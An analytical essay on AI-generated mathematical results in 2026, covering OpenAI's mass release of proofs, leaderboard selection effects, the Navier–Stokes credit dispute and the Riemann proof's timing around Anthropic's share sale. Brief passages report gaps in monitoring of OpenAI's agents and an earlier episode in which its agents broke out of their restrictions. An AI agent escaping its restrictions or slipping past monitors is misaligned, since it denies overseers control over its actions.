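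### From 100 solved problems to 722 papers

On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that a newer internal model, whose training had begun on 28 August, had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems across most areas of mathematics. The company was asking an independent group of mathematicians, known as AGMAI, how to release such results, and the group surveyed the profession and received more than 600 replies. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says OpenAI prompted the survey by announcing many results "without giving details", and asks companies to report their failures and how they chose their problems. Outsiders could not yet check the theorems or how they had been selected.

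OpenAI published the details on 6 October, when it released 722 papers on 372 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised statistics on the problems attempted, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports a total of about 4,000. So the model made at least some progress on about 9% of the problems it tried. This disclosure was missing in August, and it covers far more problems than Google DeepMind's 353.

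The success rate depends on what counts as a success. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and solved special cases of another 27%. If only full solutions counted, the success rate would be about 6%.

The success rate also depends on which problems the company tries. Leech and colleagues compare the 9% with a success rate of 45% that they attribute to an earlier OpenAI announcement. The rate could have fallen without the model getting worse, because a company that tries its most promising problems first will succeed less often on the rest. OpenAI didn't explain in its October announcement how it had chosen the 4,000 problems, so a mathematician can't tell whether the 9% applies to open problems in general, to well-known ones, or to ones that somebody had already judged suitable for AI.

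Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This rules out the kind of 10,000-agent effort that OpenAI had used for the Navier–Stokes equations, but the company could still have sent the same prompt many times. The average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per result, including failures, was between about $1,100 and $11,000.

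Some of the most impressive results don't fit these averages. One paper takes a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which was still open in October. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line, and the paper rules out a quarter of the strip where they might otherwise lie. OpenAI said that this result didn't come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. The 9% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often the model could produce a comparable result, or at what price.

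OpenAI also published prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results. Readers who want to see how the model works therefore have a sample of under 3%, which the company chose.

Trying thousands of problems produces more errors as well as more successes. The model presumably produced something for many of the roughly 3,600 problems it didn't solve. If it wrote a wrong proof for each of them and OpenAI's checks missed one in a hundred, 36 of the announced results would be false, about a tenth of the total. Lean removes most of this risk when the formal statement matches the intended one, but Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for only 42% of the release. Besides the three papers it withdrew, OpenAI had repaired 14 proofs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier.

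One mistake could also remove several successes from the count, because some of the results depend on others. One paper concerns a variant of Hilbert's tenth problem. The original asks whether any procedure can decide if an equation has a solution in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that none can. The variant asks the same about solutions in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new papers in the release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

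The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) objected to the size of the release, calling the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. This objection conflicts with the complaint about cherry-picking, because a company that publishes everything to avoid looking selective overwhelms the people who have to read it. OpenAI could have answered both complaints by publishing the full list of 4,000 problems with their outcomes and releasing the papers more slowly.

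### Private tests before a public score

This kind of selection predates the mathematical announcements. Users of Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating, as games do for chess players, and AI companies advertise high ratings.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that LMArena let a few large companies privately test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only one score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings 17 points apart. If chance typically moves a rating by 10 points, the highest-rated of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high.

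Private testing also gives a company more of the site's questions and votes, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights together received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on such data improved a model's results on similar questions by as much as 112% in relative terms. Several members of the team had a conflict of interest because they worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, but this does not change how many versions Meta tested.

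LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and a flawed simulation, that it had publicly described its testing policy in 2024, and that any company could submit models. It also argued that a company is not treated unfairly just because another chooses to run more tests. This argument has some merit, since a company that tests 27 versions and releases the one people like best is doing ordinary product development, and the model may really be better. Only the part of the score that comes from luck is misleading, and it shrinks as people vote on the released model.

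The defence fails if the company releases a different model. In April 2025 Meta advertised the second-place LMArena rating of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked far lower. LMArena said it had expected Meta to interpret its policy differently, and it revised the rules but did not end private testing. In August 2025 its users were rating an anonymous image model called nano-banana, which Google released that month as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

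New votes gradually correct a rating that was high by luck, but nothing similar corrects a lucky success on an open problem, because the problem is no longer open and can't be used for the same test again.

### What selection can't explain

Choosing which results to announce doesn't affect whether a proof is correct. If a model has solved a problem that specialists had failed to solve, that is an achievement however many problems the company tried. Mathematicians don't publish lists of their failures either, and nobody thinks less of their theorems. The comparison with mathematicians fails only when a company offers the theorem as evidence of what its product will do for others.

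Hiding failures can make a mediocre model look good, but it can't do much for a very weak one, because even one success shows some minimum ability. Bloom's catalogue had 1,179 problems in early 2026. If a model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of solving each problem and tried each once, it would have only about a 1% chance of solving any.

Long lists of successes further weaken the charge of cherry-picking. To produce 372 results at a success rate of 0.1%, OpenAI would have needed 372,000 problems, far more than the 4,000 it reported. TechSpot also points out that hundreds of results allow a broader test of a model than a single, heavily funded success.

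The best evidence against cherry-picking comes from lists of problems that the company didn't choose. Leech and colleagues count apparent solutions to 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics. If that ranking existed before the release, the model solved at least 18% of an outside list, however many of the 500 OpenAI tried. The figure would fall if some of the proofs were wrong.

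When outsiders set the problems, OpenAI has also reported on all of them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) covers its model's attempts at all ten problems in the February round. In the third round, held in October, First Proof (2026) ran the systems itself and published both failures and successes. GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten problems correctly, and the best system, which an academic team had built on top of Astra, answered nine. All ten were known to have proofs of at most 12 pages, so they were probably easier than most famous open problems. With only ten problems, Astra's true success rate on similar problems could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Astra's attempts at all ten cost $36 in total.

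## Whether users' unpublished work reached the model

In First Proof's second round, contributors could discuss their problems only with AI services that kept no record. No such rule applied to Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who for months put drafts of their unpublished work on fluid equations into OpenAI's Codex. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems. The approach sounded to Buckmaster much like their own. If the drafts helped, OpenAI got experts' ideas from a paying customer.

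The pair's work could have reached OpenAI in several ways. An employee or an AI agent could have read the sessions, or the sessions could have entered the training data without anyone reading them. OpenAI could also have learned from a rumour about the pair that such a problem was within reach. OpenAI denies that anyone read the sessions, says an effect through training is unlikely, and admits that a rumour prompted its effort. Buckmaster says he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and isn't accusing anyone, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*.

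### The problem and the drafts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids with viscosity, or internal friction, and the Euler equations describe fluids without it. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, accepts a proof of any one of four statements. Two of them, A and B, are that the flow always stays smooth. The other two, C and D, are that it can break down, and a solver proving either one may apply an outside force that stays smooth even at the moment of blowup.

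Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, built their programme around flows driven by a force, while most specialists worked without one. As Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains, they combine an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows, called layers, into one flow that blows up. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the combined force was rough, so their results did not meet the Clay criteria.

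Buckmaster and Alpöge set out to make the force smooth. *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), their paper with Matei Coiculescu on fluids in porous materials, describes how they used AI. Claude identified the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduced the argument. Claude and Codex then wrote most of the text and kept track of the constants, while the mathematicians supplied the ideas for adapting the method. The Codex sessions therefore probably contained the pair's strategy as well as draft text.

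### From the rumour to the announcement

On 15 August the pair obtained a blowup with smooth forcing for the Euler equations, and a week later they had verified it in Lean. They also had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. OpenAI began training its new internal model on 28 August.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company heard rumours on Tuesday 1 September that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. For Navier–Stokes, some groups received statements A and B, and others received C and D.

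The rumour was wrong in nearly every detail. According to his posts, collected in eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week*, Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI tried to trace it and found that the OpenAI employees spreading it couldn't name a source outside the company. He later heard that in the original rumour, Claude had proved both Navier–Stokes and the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, true, but the pair had solved neither problem.

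On Thursday 3 September Buckmaster wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI. He said that the rumour was probably about him and Alpöge, that people were confused about which problem it concerned, and that the collaboration was personal. He didn't describe the method. The mathematician replied that day, offering computing power and asking for details so that they could avoid competing. OpenAI says its agents had been running for two days by then.

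Meanwhile, nearly 100 of those agents had taken about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof and expanded the successful group to around 10,000 agents. They finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first launch, and the Lean verification took another 17 hours.

On Sunday 6 September, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI had two calls with Buckmaster. Buckmaster says he received two proposals: he and Alpöge could post their Euler result and OpenAI would announce Navier–Stokes the next day, or Buckmaster could then write up the Navier–Stokes proof alone, acknowledging that OpenAI's model had found it. He declined both and said he would go public if OpenAI released its result as proposed. He says the reply was, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck has apologised for those words and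 says he retracted them immediately, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Bubeck also says Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press.

At 11:58 p.m. on Monday 7 September, Buckmaster published the pair's results and his account of the calls. OpenAI announced its proof the next day and acknowledged that the pair's result on the Euler equations with a force came first.

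The two sides also disagree about how much people contributed. Bubeck first told Alpöge that the model produced the proof "with very little human input". Buckmaster says it emerged during the calls that a whole team had worked on the problem and had tried several things. OpenAI's announcement supports Buckmaster, since it describes people moving agents between problems, passing on the Euler proof and using Codex to pool the groups' best insights. Bubeck may still be right that people contributed little to the mathematics itself, because he says nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics.

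### Did anyone read the sessions?

OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before publication, and that they accessed "no specific user data" to solve the problem. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown added that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts and that the model ran without live web access. The agents could read a saved copy of the internet, but that copy can't have contained papers that Buckmaster hadn't yet posted.

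Bubeck's first text to Alpöge, which he has confirmed is genuine, supports the denial. In it, he announced a proof of Navier–Stokes and offered the pair "all the academic accolades". The offer makes sense only if he believed they had solved the same problem, and he says he was surprised to learn on the call that they had solved Euler. Anyone who had read their sessions would have known that. He also sent the text before there was a public dispute in which to defend himself. The text is weaker evidence of what all his colleagues knew, and it has no bearing on whether the pair's work was used in training.

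OpenAI's assurance about the agents is harder to check than its assurance about the staff. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI says it monitored and isolated them, but Brown acknowledged that its monitors used to run only on deployed models, not during evaluations. TNW notes that no monitor detected an earlier incident involving a hijacked German wiki. No public evidence suggests that these agents reached user data, but confirming that they didn't would require their full logs.

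### Could the sessions have entered the training data?

A company can train on a conversation without any of its employees reading it. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI may train on personal ChatGPT and Codex content unless the user opts out, but by default excludes business products and access through its developer interface. Buckmaster thought his prompts were private, according to Scientific American. Live Science couldn't establish which kind of account he had. He paid for it from his research funds, but an academic can use a grant to buy either kind.

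In its denial on 8 September, OpenAI said it was unlikely that de-identified data from the pair's sessions had "helped improve our models", but that it could not exclude the possibility. De-identified data has had names and similar details removed. *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an essay by a Belgian researcher, points out that such data can still contain a strategy, a sequence of lemmas or a description of the main obstacle.

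"Improve our models" could also mean anything from training a model on the drafts themselves to OpenAI recording only that a user rejected an answer. Months of two experts' corrections to a model's arguments about fluids would be valuable training material even without the final proof. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, complains that AI companies don't explain what such phrases mean in practice.

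Buckmaster wrote that because OpenAI had been training the model since 28 August, the company was "openly admitting" that it had used data from after the pair found their result. The date doesn't show that, because a model that starts training on 28 August can learn entirely from text collected in the spring. But the date does rule out the defence that OpenAI had finished the model before the result existed. The company also switched its agents to a further-trained version during the run, so the relevant training may have continued into September.

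According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, OpenAI went further on 9 September, telling the New York Times that it was "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts over the previous two months to have influenced the system, even through training. That period began around 9 July, so it covers the August breakthrough and everything after it.

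The new statement is consistent with the earlier one, because the earlier one covered both men and had no time limit. The new one leaves out any sessions Alpöge had on his own and everything before July. Progress was slow then, but the pair may already have explained to Codex why they thought a smooth force would work.

The quoted statement gives no reason. A cut-off date for training data would be a good one. If OpenAI closed the data for every stage of training before July, the August drafts couldn't have been in it. The two-month limit suggests a reason of this kind, because account settings that excluded Buckmaster's sessions would normally have excluded the older ones too, unless he changed the settings in July.

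### What a rumour is worth

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company tried the problem because of rumours about Anthropic's models and was "curious if ours could do it too", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. OpenAI also cites its new model's jump in performance as a reason, so it might have tried the problem anyway, but perhaps later or with fewer agents.

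Even a bare rumour of success can be valuable, because it changes how much a company is willing to spend. OpenAI estimated that the whole effort would cost a customer about $15 million. If a company gives such an effort a 2% chance of success, it should expect to spend $750 million per success. If a rumour raises its estimate to 25%, the figure falls to $60 million. These percentages are illustrative, but a change of that size could make a reckless project reasonable.

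Willison compares this to computer security, where the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy has observed that a rumour of a flaw is now enough for someone using AI agents to find it. Even a false rumour can prompt a search. OpenAI began its search because it believed someone at Anthropic might have solved Navier–Stokes, though nobody there had.

A rumour can also reveal which problem someone has solved, whether the answer is yes or no, and what method worked. The version Glazer heard named Navier–Stokes but gave the wrong answer, since "proved true" suggests statements A and B. OpenAI says it concentrated on Navier–Stokes because its agents had solved Euler.

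The method matters most to Buckmaster. He knew of almost nobody else pursuing smooth forcing, and he doubted that a model would arrive at it within days from the problem statement alone. He wrote that hearing the word "forced" was "a bright red flag". He is right that few people were taking this route. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes Martínez-Zoroa as saying that most other groups were considering the problem without a force.

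But the official problem already contains this hint. Statement C allows a smooth force, so an agent asked to prove it knows it may use one, and has no reason to share the specialists' preference for doing without. OpenAI's agents could presumably also find Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers in their copy of the internet. The choice of a forced blowup is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI had inside information.

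The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had added the force only after hearing about the pair's method. Buckmaster says he was told that work started on the unforced problem. The economist Kevin Bryan wrote that OpenAI had pursued a path "partly based on rumors of a strategy that might work", without saying how he knew. OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify when each group received its statement. Dated prompts would show whether the agents had statement C from the first day.

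The effect on other mathematicians is the same whether or not users' unpublished work reached the model. Terence Tao, quoted in Gizmodo's *The Fight Over OpenAI’s Math Breakthrough*, warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions at all if a rumour alone can set off such an effort.

### How similar the proofs are

The first accounts disagreed on whether OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a similar method to the pair's. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported after the company's press briefing that it did, while Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different.

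Both descriptions are defensible, judging by the account of Lei and Ren (2026), two specialists at Fudan University in Shanghai. Their paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II*, explains OpenAI's proof and compares it with earlier work. In the constructions by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and by Alpöge and Buckmaster, the blowup comes from an endless sequence in which a flow amplifies a finely oscillating layer, the combined flow amplifies a still finer one, and so on.

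OpenAI's proof starts with a single shrinking vortex that speeds up without limit. By itself, this vortex doesn't satisfy the equations, because it lacks some of the momentum it needs. The outside force could supply that momentum, but the force would then become infinite too, which the Clay rules forbid. The proof therefore supplies the momentum with small, rapidly oscillating pulses.

A pulse can do this even though its velocity averages roughly zero, because the flow of momentum depends on products of velocities. Similarly, cos x averages zero over a full cycle, but cos² x averages one half. The vortex amplifies each pulse before viscosity damps it. Further rounds of correction shrink what remains until a smooth force can account for it.

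Both proofs use a smooth force and oscillations that the flow amplifies. The oscillations cause the blowup in the pair's published proof, whereas in OpenAI's they repair a flow that is already blowing up.

Using oscillations to produce a desired average is also central to convex integration, a technique Buckmaster has used in his published work on Navier–Stokes. This similarity doesn't show that his drafts reached the model, because the model could have learned the technique from his published papers or from the many others that use it.

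On the day of the announcement, Alpöge wrote that OpenAI's proof looked less like the one the pair had published than like another Euler proof they had, whose method had inspired the pun "smooth criminale". The pun presumably refers to Craik and Criminale, who studied waves in simple background flows. Lei and Ren list that work among the forerunners of OpenAI's pulses, which gives Alpöge's first impression some support. The most important comparison is therefore with a proof that outsiders had not seen.

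Even a close match between the drafts and OpenAI's proof wouldn't show that OpenAI had used the drafts, because both could have started from Craik and Criminale's published work. An unnecessary lemma, an odd constant or an error that appeared in both but nowhere in the literature would be better evidence. But the two mathematicians wrote their drafts with help from OpenAI's models. If Codex suggested the odd constant, a later OpenAI model might choose it again without having had access to the drafts. The session logs would show whether the mathematicians or Codex introduced it.

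Differences between the proofs don't rule out help either, because a model might have learned from the sessions only that smooth forcing worked for Euler, then found its own way to use it. OpenAI's Euler result is better evidence of independence. It establishes blowup with no force, which is a stronger theorem because zero counts as a smooth force, and the agents couldn't have obtained it just by copying a proof that needed a force.

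### Employers on both sides

Alpöge has worked for Anthropic since 2024. He and Buckmaster describe their project as personal, with no agreement involving either employer. Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models for the Euler proof, and that he therefore couldn't treat Alpöge as an independent academic. If they did use those models, Alpöge's job gave the project access that outsiders couldn't buy. That access would tie the project to Anthropic, much as free computing credits would, even if nobody at Anthropic directed the work.

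The disputed calls involved an OpenAI employee and the co-author of an Anthropic employee. Bubeck, Brown and Altman all have an interest in defending OpenAI. Alpöge's employer benefits if OpenAI looks bad, and Buckmaster has an interest in protecting his own credit. These interests are a reason to trust the dated texts and e-mails over anyone's memory, but they don't show whose memory is wrong.

Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge's removal as an author. Bubeck says he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work. He says he only said it would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic, because he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to author OpenAI's proof. Both accounts can be true if they refer to the proposed write-up of the Navier–Stokes proof, although Live Science says the request concerned the pair's own paper.

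The Belgian essay argues that working for a competitor is no scientific reason to exclude a collaborator from authorship. This principle protects contributors, and neither Alpöge nor Buckmaster had knowingly contributed to OpenAI's proof. But OpenAI was willing to make Buckmaster lead author of a rewrite, and Alpöge could have done the same work. Bubeck also didn't want to give a competitor's employee access to OpenAI's internal model. This normal commercial concern justifies keeping Alpöge away from the model, but hardly from a proof that OpenAI was about to publish.

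The pair's later work has changed the question of credit. In November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. *On a potential type II singular model of the Navier Stokes equations* (2026) notes that Claude found the proof under their guidance. Many specialists had considered the unforced case the real problem. Howlett reports that three mathematicians had shown in September that OpenAI's method could never solve it.

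The mechanism also differs. *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (Lei and Ren, 2026) classifies the pair's blowup as Type I, meaning that the speed grows no faster than a constant times 1/√(time remaining). In OpenAI's blowup the speed grows slightly faster, which makes it Type II. The pair can therefore claim the version that specialists cared about most, but this doesn't show whether their earlier sessions helped OpenAI with the Type II version.

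### What would settle it

Buckmaster has called for an independent investigation. TNW wrote in September that neither side's account had been independently tested, and no outside audit appears to have become public since. OpenAI has published its proof, the Lean code and a description of the run. It says it offered to show the pair all its prompts, but it doesn't appear to have released the agents' logs or the cutoff dates for its training data.

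An auditor could begin with the access logs, which should record every person and program that opened the pair's sessions before 5 September. To test whether the drafts reached the model through training, the auditor would need to search the training data. Removing names leaves equations intact, so a search for distinctive formulas should find any copied drafts. The search could miss a summary or an exercise that OpenAI had derived from them.

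OpenAI could also test whether its model predicts the exact wording of the drafts better than paraphrases of the same mathematics. A clear difference would suggest that the model was trained on the drafts. The test should include a second model that couldn't have been trained on them, because some sentences are easier to predict than others.

The most direct test would be to train the same model without the pair's sessions and repeat the run. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion of the effort's 300 billion tokens, which would cost roughly $6.5 million at the customer price, and retraining would add to that. A single failure by the retrained model would prove little, since even the original might not succeed every time. A cheaper test would be to ask both models hundreds of times how they would attack statement C, and count how often each proposed a vortex repaired by pulses.

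Some evidence may already be legally protected. TNW reports that fifteen state attorneys general ordered OpenAI to preserve evidence about an earlier episode in which its agents broke out of their restrictions, though it isn't clear that the order covers these logs. The quickest check, which needs no audit, is for Buckmaster and Alpöge to say which Codex plans they used and whether they had opted out of training. If their sessions were never eligible for training, OpenAI could have trained on them only by breaking its own rules.

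## Announcements near a share sale, and what the law requires

Anthropic's shares began trading on Thursday 19 November 2026, after the most valuable initial public offering (a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history. The company raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), which carried an Associated Press report. The next day Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, posted a four-page letter on his personal website, along with the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The announcement came ten weeks after his dispute with OpenAI over Navier–Stokes, and it raised questions about his employer.

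A company has the most to gain from a showcase result while investors are deciding what its shares are worth. Nobody has shown anything wrong with the Riemann proof, so the suspicion is about its timing and how much credit Claude deserves.

### Alpöge's account

Alpöge says he found the proof late on Sunday 15 November, four days before trading began. He then messaged Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to ask about "my ability to announce".

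Alpöge also addressed the timing in his letter, which Guo Ruidong summarises in a Caixin opinion piece, *证明黎曼猜想，是一场踩中IPO节点的意外吗* ("Was proving the Riemann hypothesis an accident that coincided with the IPO?", 2026). Alpöge conceded that the timing was terrible but denied that the release was a publicity stunt. He said he had finished the final checks only the day before, and that waiting longer risked complications. Guo adds that there is no public report on whether Amodei replied.

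Anthropic had published no official announcement by Friday afternoon, according to *Anthropic researcher claims to have proven Riemann hypothesis using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026), and it didn't answer the Associated Press. This silence is weak evidence of restraint, because the news spread around the world without a press release, and lawyers usually advise companies to keep quiet in the weeks around a share sale.

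Alpöge was more specific about his own part in the work than most people who announce such results. *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* (The News International, 2026) reports that over about six weeks he used a version of Claude that the public can't buy. The timeline in his letter, which Mowshowitz summarises, starts on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had announced and ends 41 days later, on 16 November. Marcus, however, wrote that Alpöge and the AI had worked together for months. Both accounts may be right if Marcus counts earlier work. Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis in August but made significant progress on a related problem, according to Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*.

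Alpöge also credits Claude with one particular idea. The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Stepanov's method counts points by building a function that vanishes several times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 can vanish ten times over at no more than ten points, and requiring it to vanish more times at each point lowers that limit.

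Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing ten times over. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge writes that Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, which means a thousand lifts if X is a million. Alpöge expects the suggestion to astonish other mathematicians and says there were tens of similar moments.

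An outsider could test this with the working logs. If Claude proposed √X before Alpöge had mentioned it, the letter's claim about the example he chose is correct. But the outsider would also need to check in the logs how he steered Claude towards theta lifts, which may have been the harder step. He says one of the two ideas he wanted to combine was already new.

### What the checks settled

On the day of the release, the Association for Human Mathematics wrote that no mathematician could confirm with full certainty that the proof was correct. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence in it. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same file. Two of the checking programs have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming that ordinary set theory is sound. The checks also ran on a copy of the proof with all executable code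 removed, so malicious code in the original couldn't have interfered.

One of the first outsiders to check the proof was the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who had the published source compiled before noon in New York on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) states that he ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Claude Code only operated the checking programs, which other people wrote and anyone can run without it. Using it to check a proof by an Anthropic employee therefore matters little here, though it might look like a conflict of interest.

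A proof can be correct before mathematicians understand it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that he didn't yet understand the proof but thought he would very likely end up satisfied. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. The work with Claude had produced more than 250,000 pages.

The checks, like those on any formal proof, gave no evidence of how much Alpöge contributed or why he released the proof that Friday.

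### Mathematics as cheap publicity

The Association for Human Mathematics also made a broader charge that doesn't depend on the date. Its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that AI companies use such milestones as "little more than publicity" for the superintelligence they want to build, and that they value technical validity over clarity and understanding. It asks for democratic oversight of the companies.

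Guo argues that mathematical proofs have become the most cost-effective publicity for companies that want the public to believe in artificial general intelligence, because solving real-world problems is slow, expensive and uncertain.

He is right that proofs are cheap by these companies' standards. OpenAI's effort on the Millennium problems would have cost a customer $15 million, and Anthropic raised more than 5,000 times that in its share sale. Volunteers confirmed the Riemann proof in a day, whereas a drug trial would take years and might fail. But the low cost doesn't show whether a company wanted publicity or an honest test of its models.

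Guo goes further and says that the market had obviously priced in the good news, whatever Alpöge's motives were, but the share price shows no sign of this.

### What the shares did

Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. After the shares' debut, it was worth about $1.8 trillion, or roughly $100 a share if both valuations count the same number of shares. On Friday at 12:08 p.m., the Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee (2026) wrote in *Anthropic mathematician claims to prove Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians were excited but the shares were down about 12%. By the following Tuesday, the shares had fallen as low as $76 before recovering to just above $79, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Anthropic Stock Slumps Below IPO Price*.

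The release came before 11:43 a.m. in New York (16:43 UTC), when Sutherland's copy of the code finished compiling, so investors had most of the afternoon to react. Marcus had the time wrong when he wrote that the news came just after the market closed on Friday and barely moved the price in after-hours trading.

The fall doesn't show that investors disliked the proof. Tangermann attributes much of the weakness to a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive and to worries about an AI bubble, and one fund manager told Reuters that the shares had probably been overpriced from the start. Without the proof, they might have fallen further. To isolate the proof's effect, an analyst would need to know the exact minute of its release and compare the shares with those of other AI companies just before and after it.

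Still, any boost was too small to stand out. Many investors may have agreed with the journalist Jeremy Kahn, quoted by Marcus, that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help a business negotiate a contract or work out its taxes.

A stunt that fails is still a stunt, so the falling price doesn't clear anyone of having tried to raise it.

### Why that Friday?

The timing of the announcement does not fit the simplest theory of manipulation, that Anthropic used the proof to sell its shares for more. If that had been the aim, the company would have announced the proof after Monday, when Alpöge says the work was complete, and before it and its banks fixed the price. By Friday the buyers had already agreed to pay $83, so any later rise in the price would mainly have enriched them.

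Anthropic may still have had some money at stake. Deutscher reports that the offering raised over $93 billion, not $81 billion. The larger figure is almost exactly 15% higher, which is the usual size of an over-allotment option. This option lets the banks buy extra shares from the company at the offer price, normally within 30 days. The banks use it if the market price stays above the offer price, and the company gets the extra money, but if the price drops below the offer price, they can buy the shares more cheaply on the market. Keeping the price above $83 could therefore have been worth about $12 billion to Anthropic. This incentive would have disappeared if the banks had already used the option by the time trading began.

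Employees and founders also benefit from a high share price. But companies usually bar them from selling for several months after an offering, so a jump on the second day of trading would help them little unless it lasted.

Several innocent explanations fit the date at least as well. Alpöge's own is that the final checks ended on Thursday, which dated build files would confirm or refute. Another is that Anthropic's lawyers made him wait until the sale was over. In that case the share sale did determine the date, but the company was holding back good news rather than exploiting it.

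Alpöge may also have feared losing priority. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been working on a separate proof without AI, and had shared a draft of about 900 pages with other mathematicians months earlier. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Ravi Vakil of Stanford announced Masullo's proof hours after Alpöge's release. Alpöge's timeline also began with a public result from OpenAI, which had good reason to keep working on the problem. The September rumour had shown how quickly a competitor could start work on a problem after hearing it had been solved. Any of these could be the complication he wanted to avoid.

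On the same Friday, Alpöge also released his and Buckmaster's proof of a Navier–Stokes blowup without an outside force. Williams says it would have been huge news if the Riemann hypothesis hadn't overshadowed it. A publicist would have saved it for another week. But the same obstacle could also have delayed both of these unrelated proofs, and the share sale is an obvious candidate. That explanation would be much more likely if the Navier–Stokes proof had been ready for weeks.

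The coincidence is also smaller than it looks, because someone who finishes a proof on a Monday and publishes it within the next ten working days has a one in ten chance of choosing any particular day. It is more striking that he finished in the week of the sale. But his timeline began with a competitor's announcement on 6 October, so Anthropic is unlikely to have held back an almost complete proof for months.

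The date is therefore good evidence that Alpöge was thinking about the share sale, as his message to Amodei confirms, but it is weak evidence that he or Anthropic wanted to raise the price. Amodei's reply and any advice from the company's lawyers would be much better evidence of their intentions.

### Publicity during a share sale

US law gives companies a strong reason to keep quiet before a sale. Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 bars a company from offering shares to the public until it has filed a registration statement, which describes its business, finances and risks. From then until the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lets the sale go ahead, the company may make written offers only through its prospectus or other documents it files under similar conditions.

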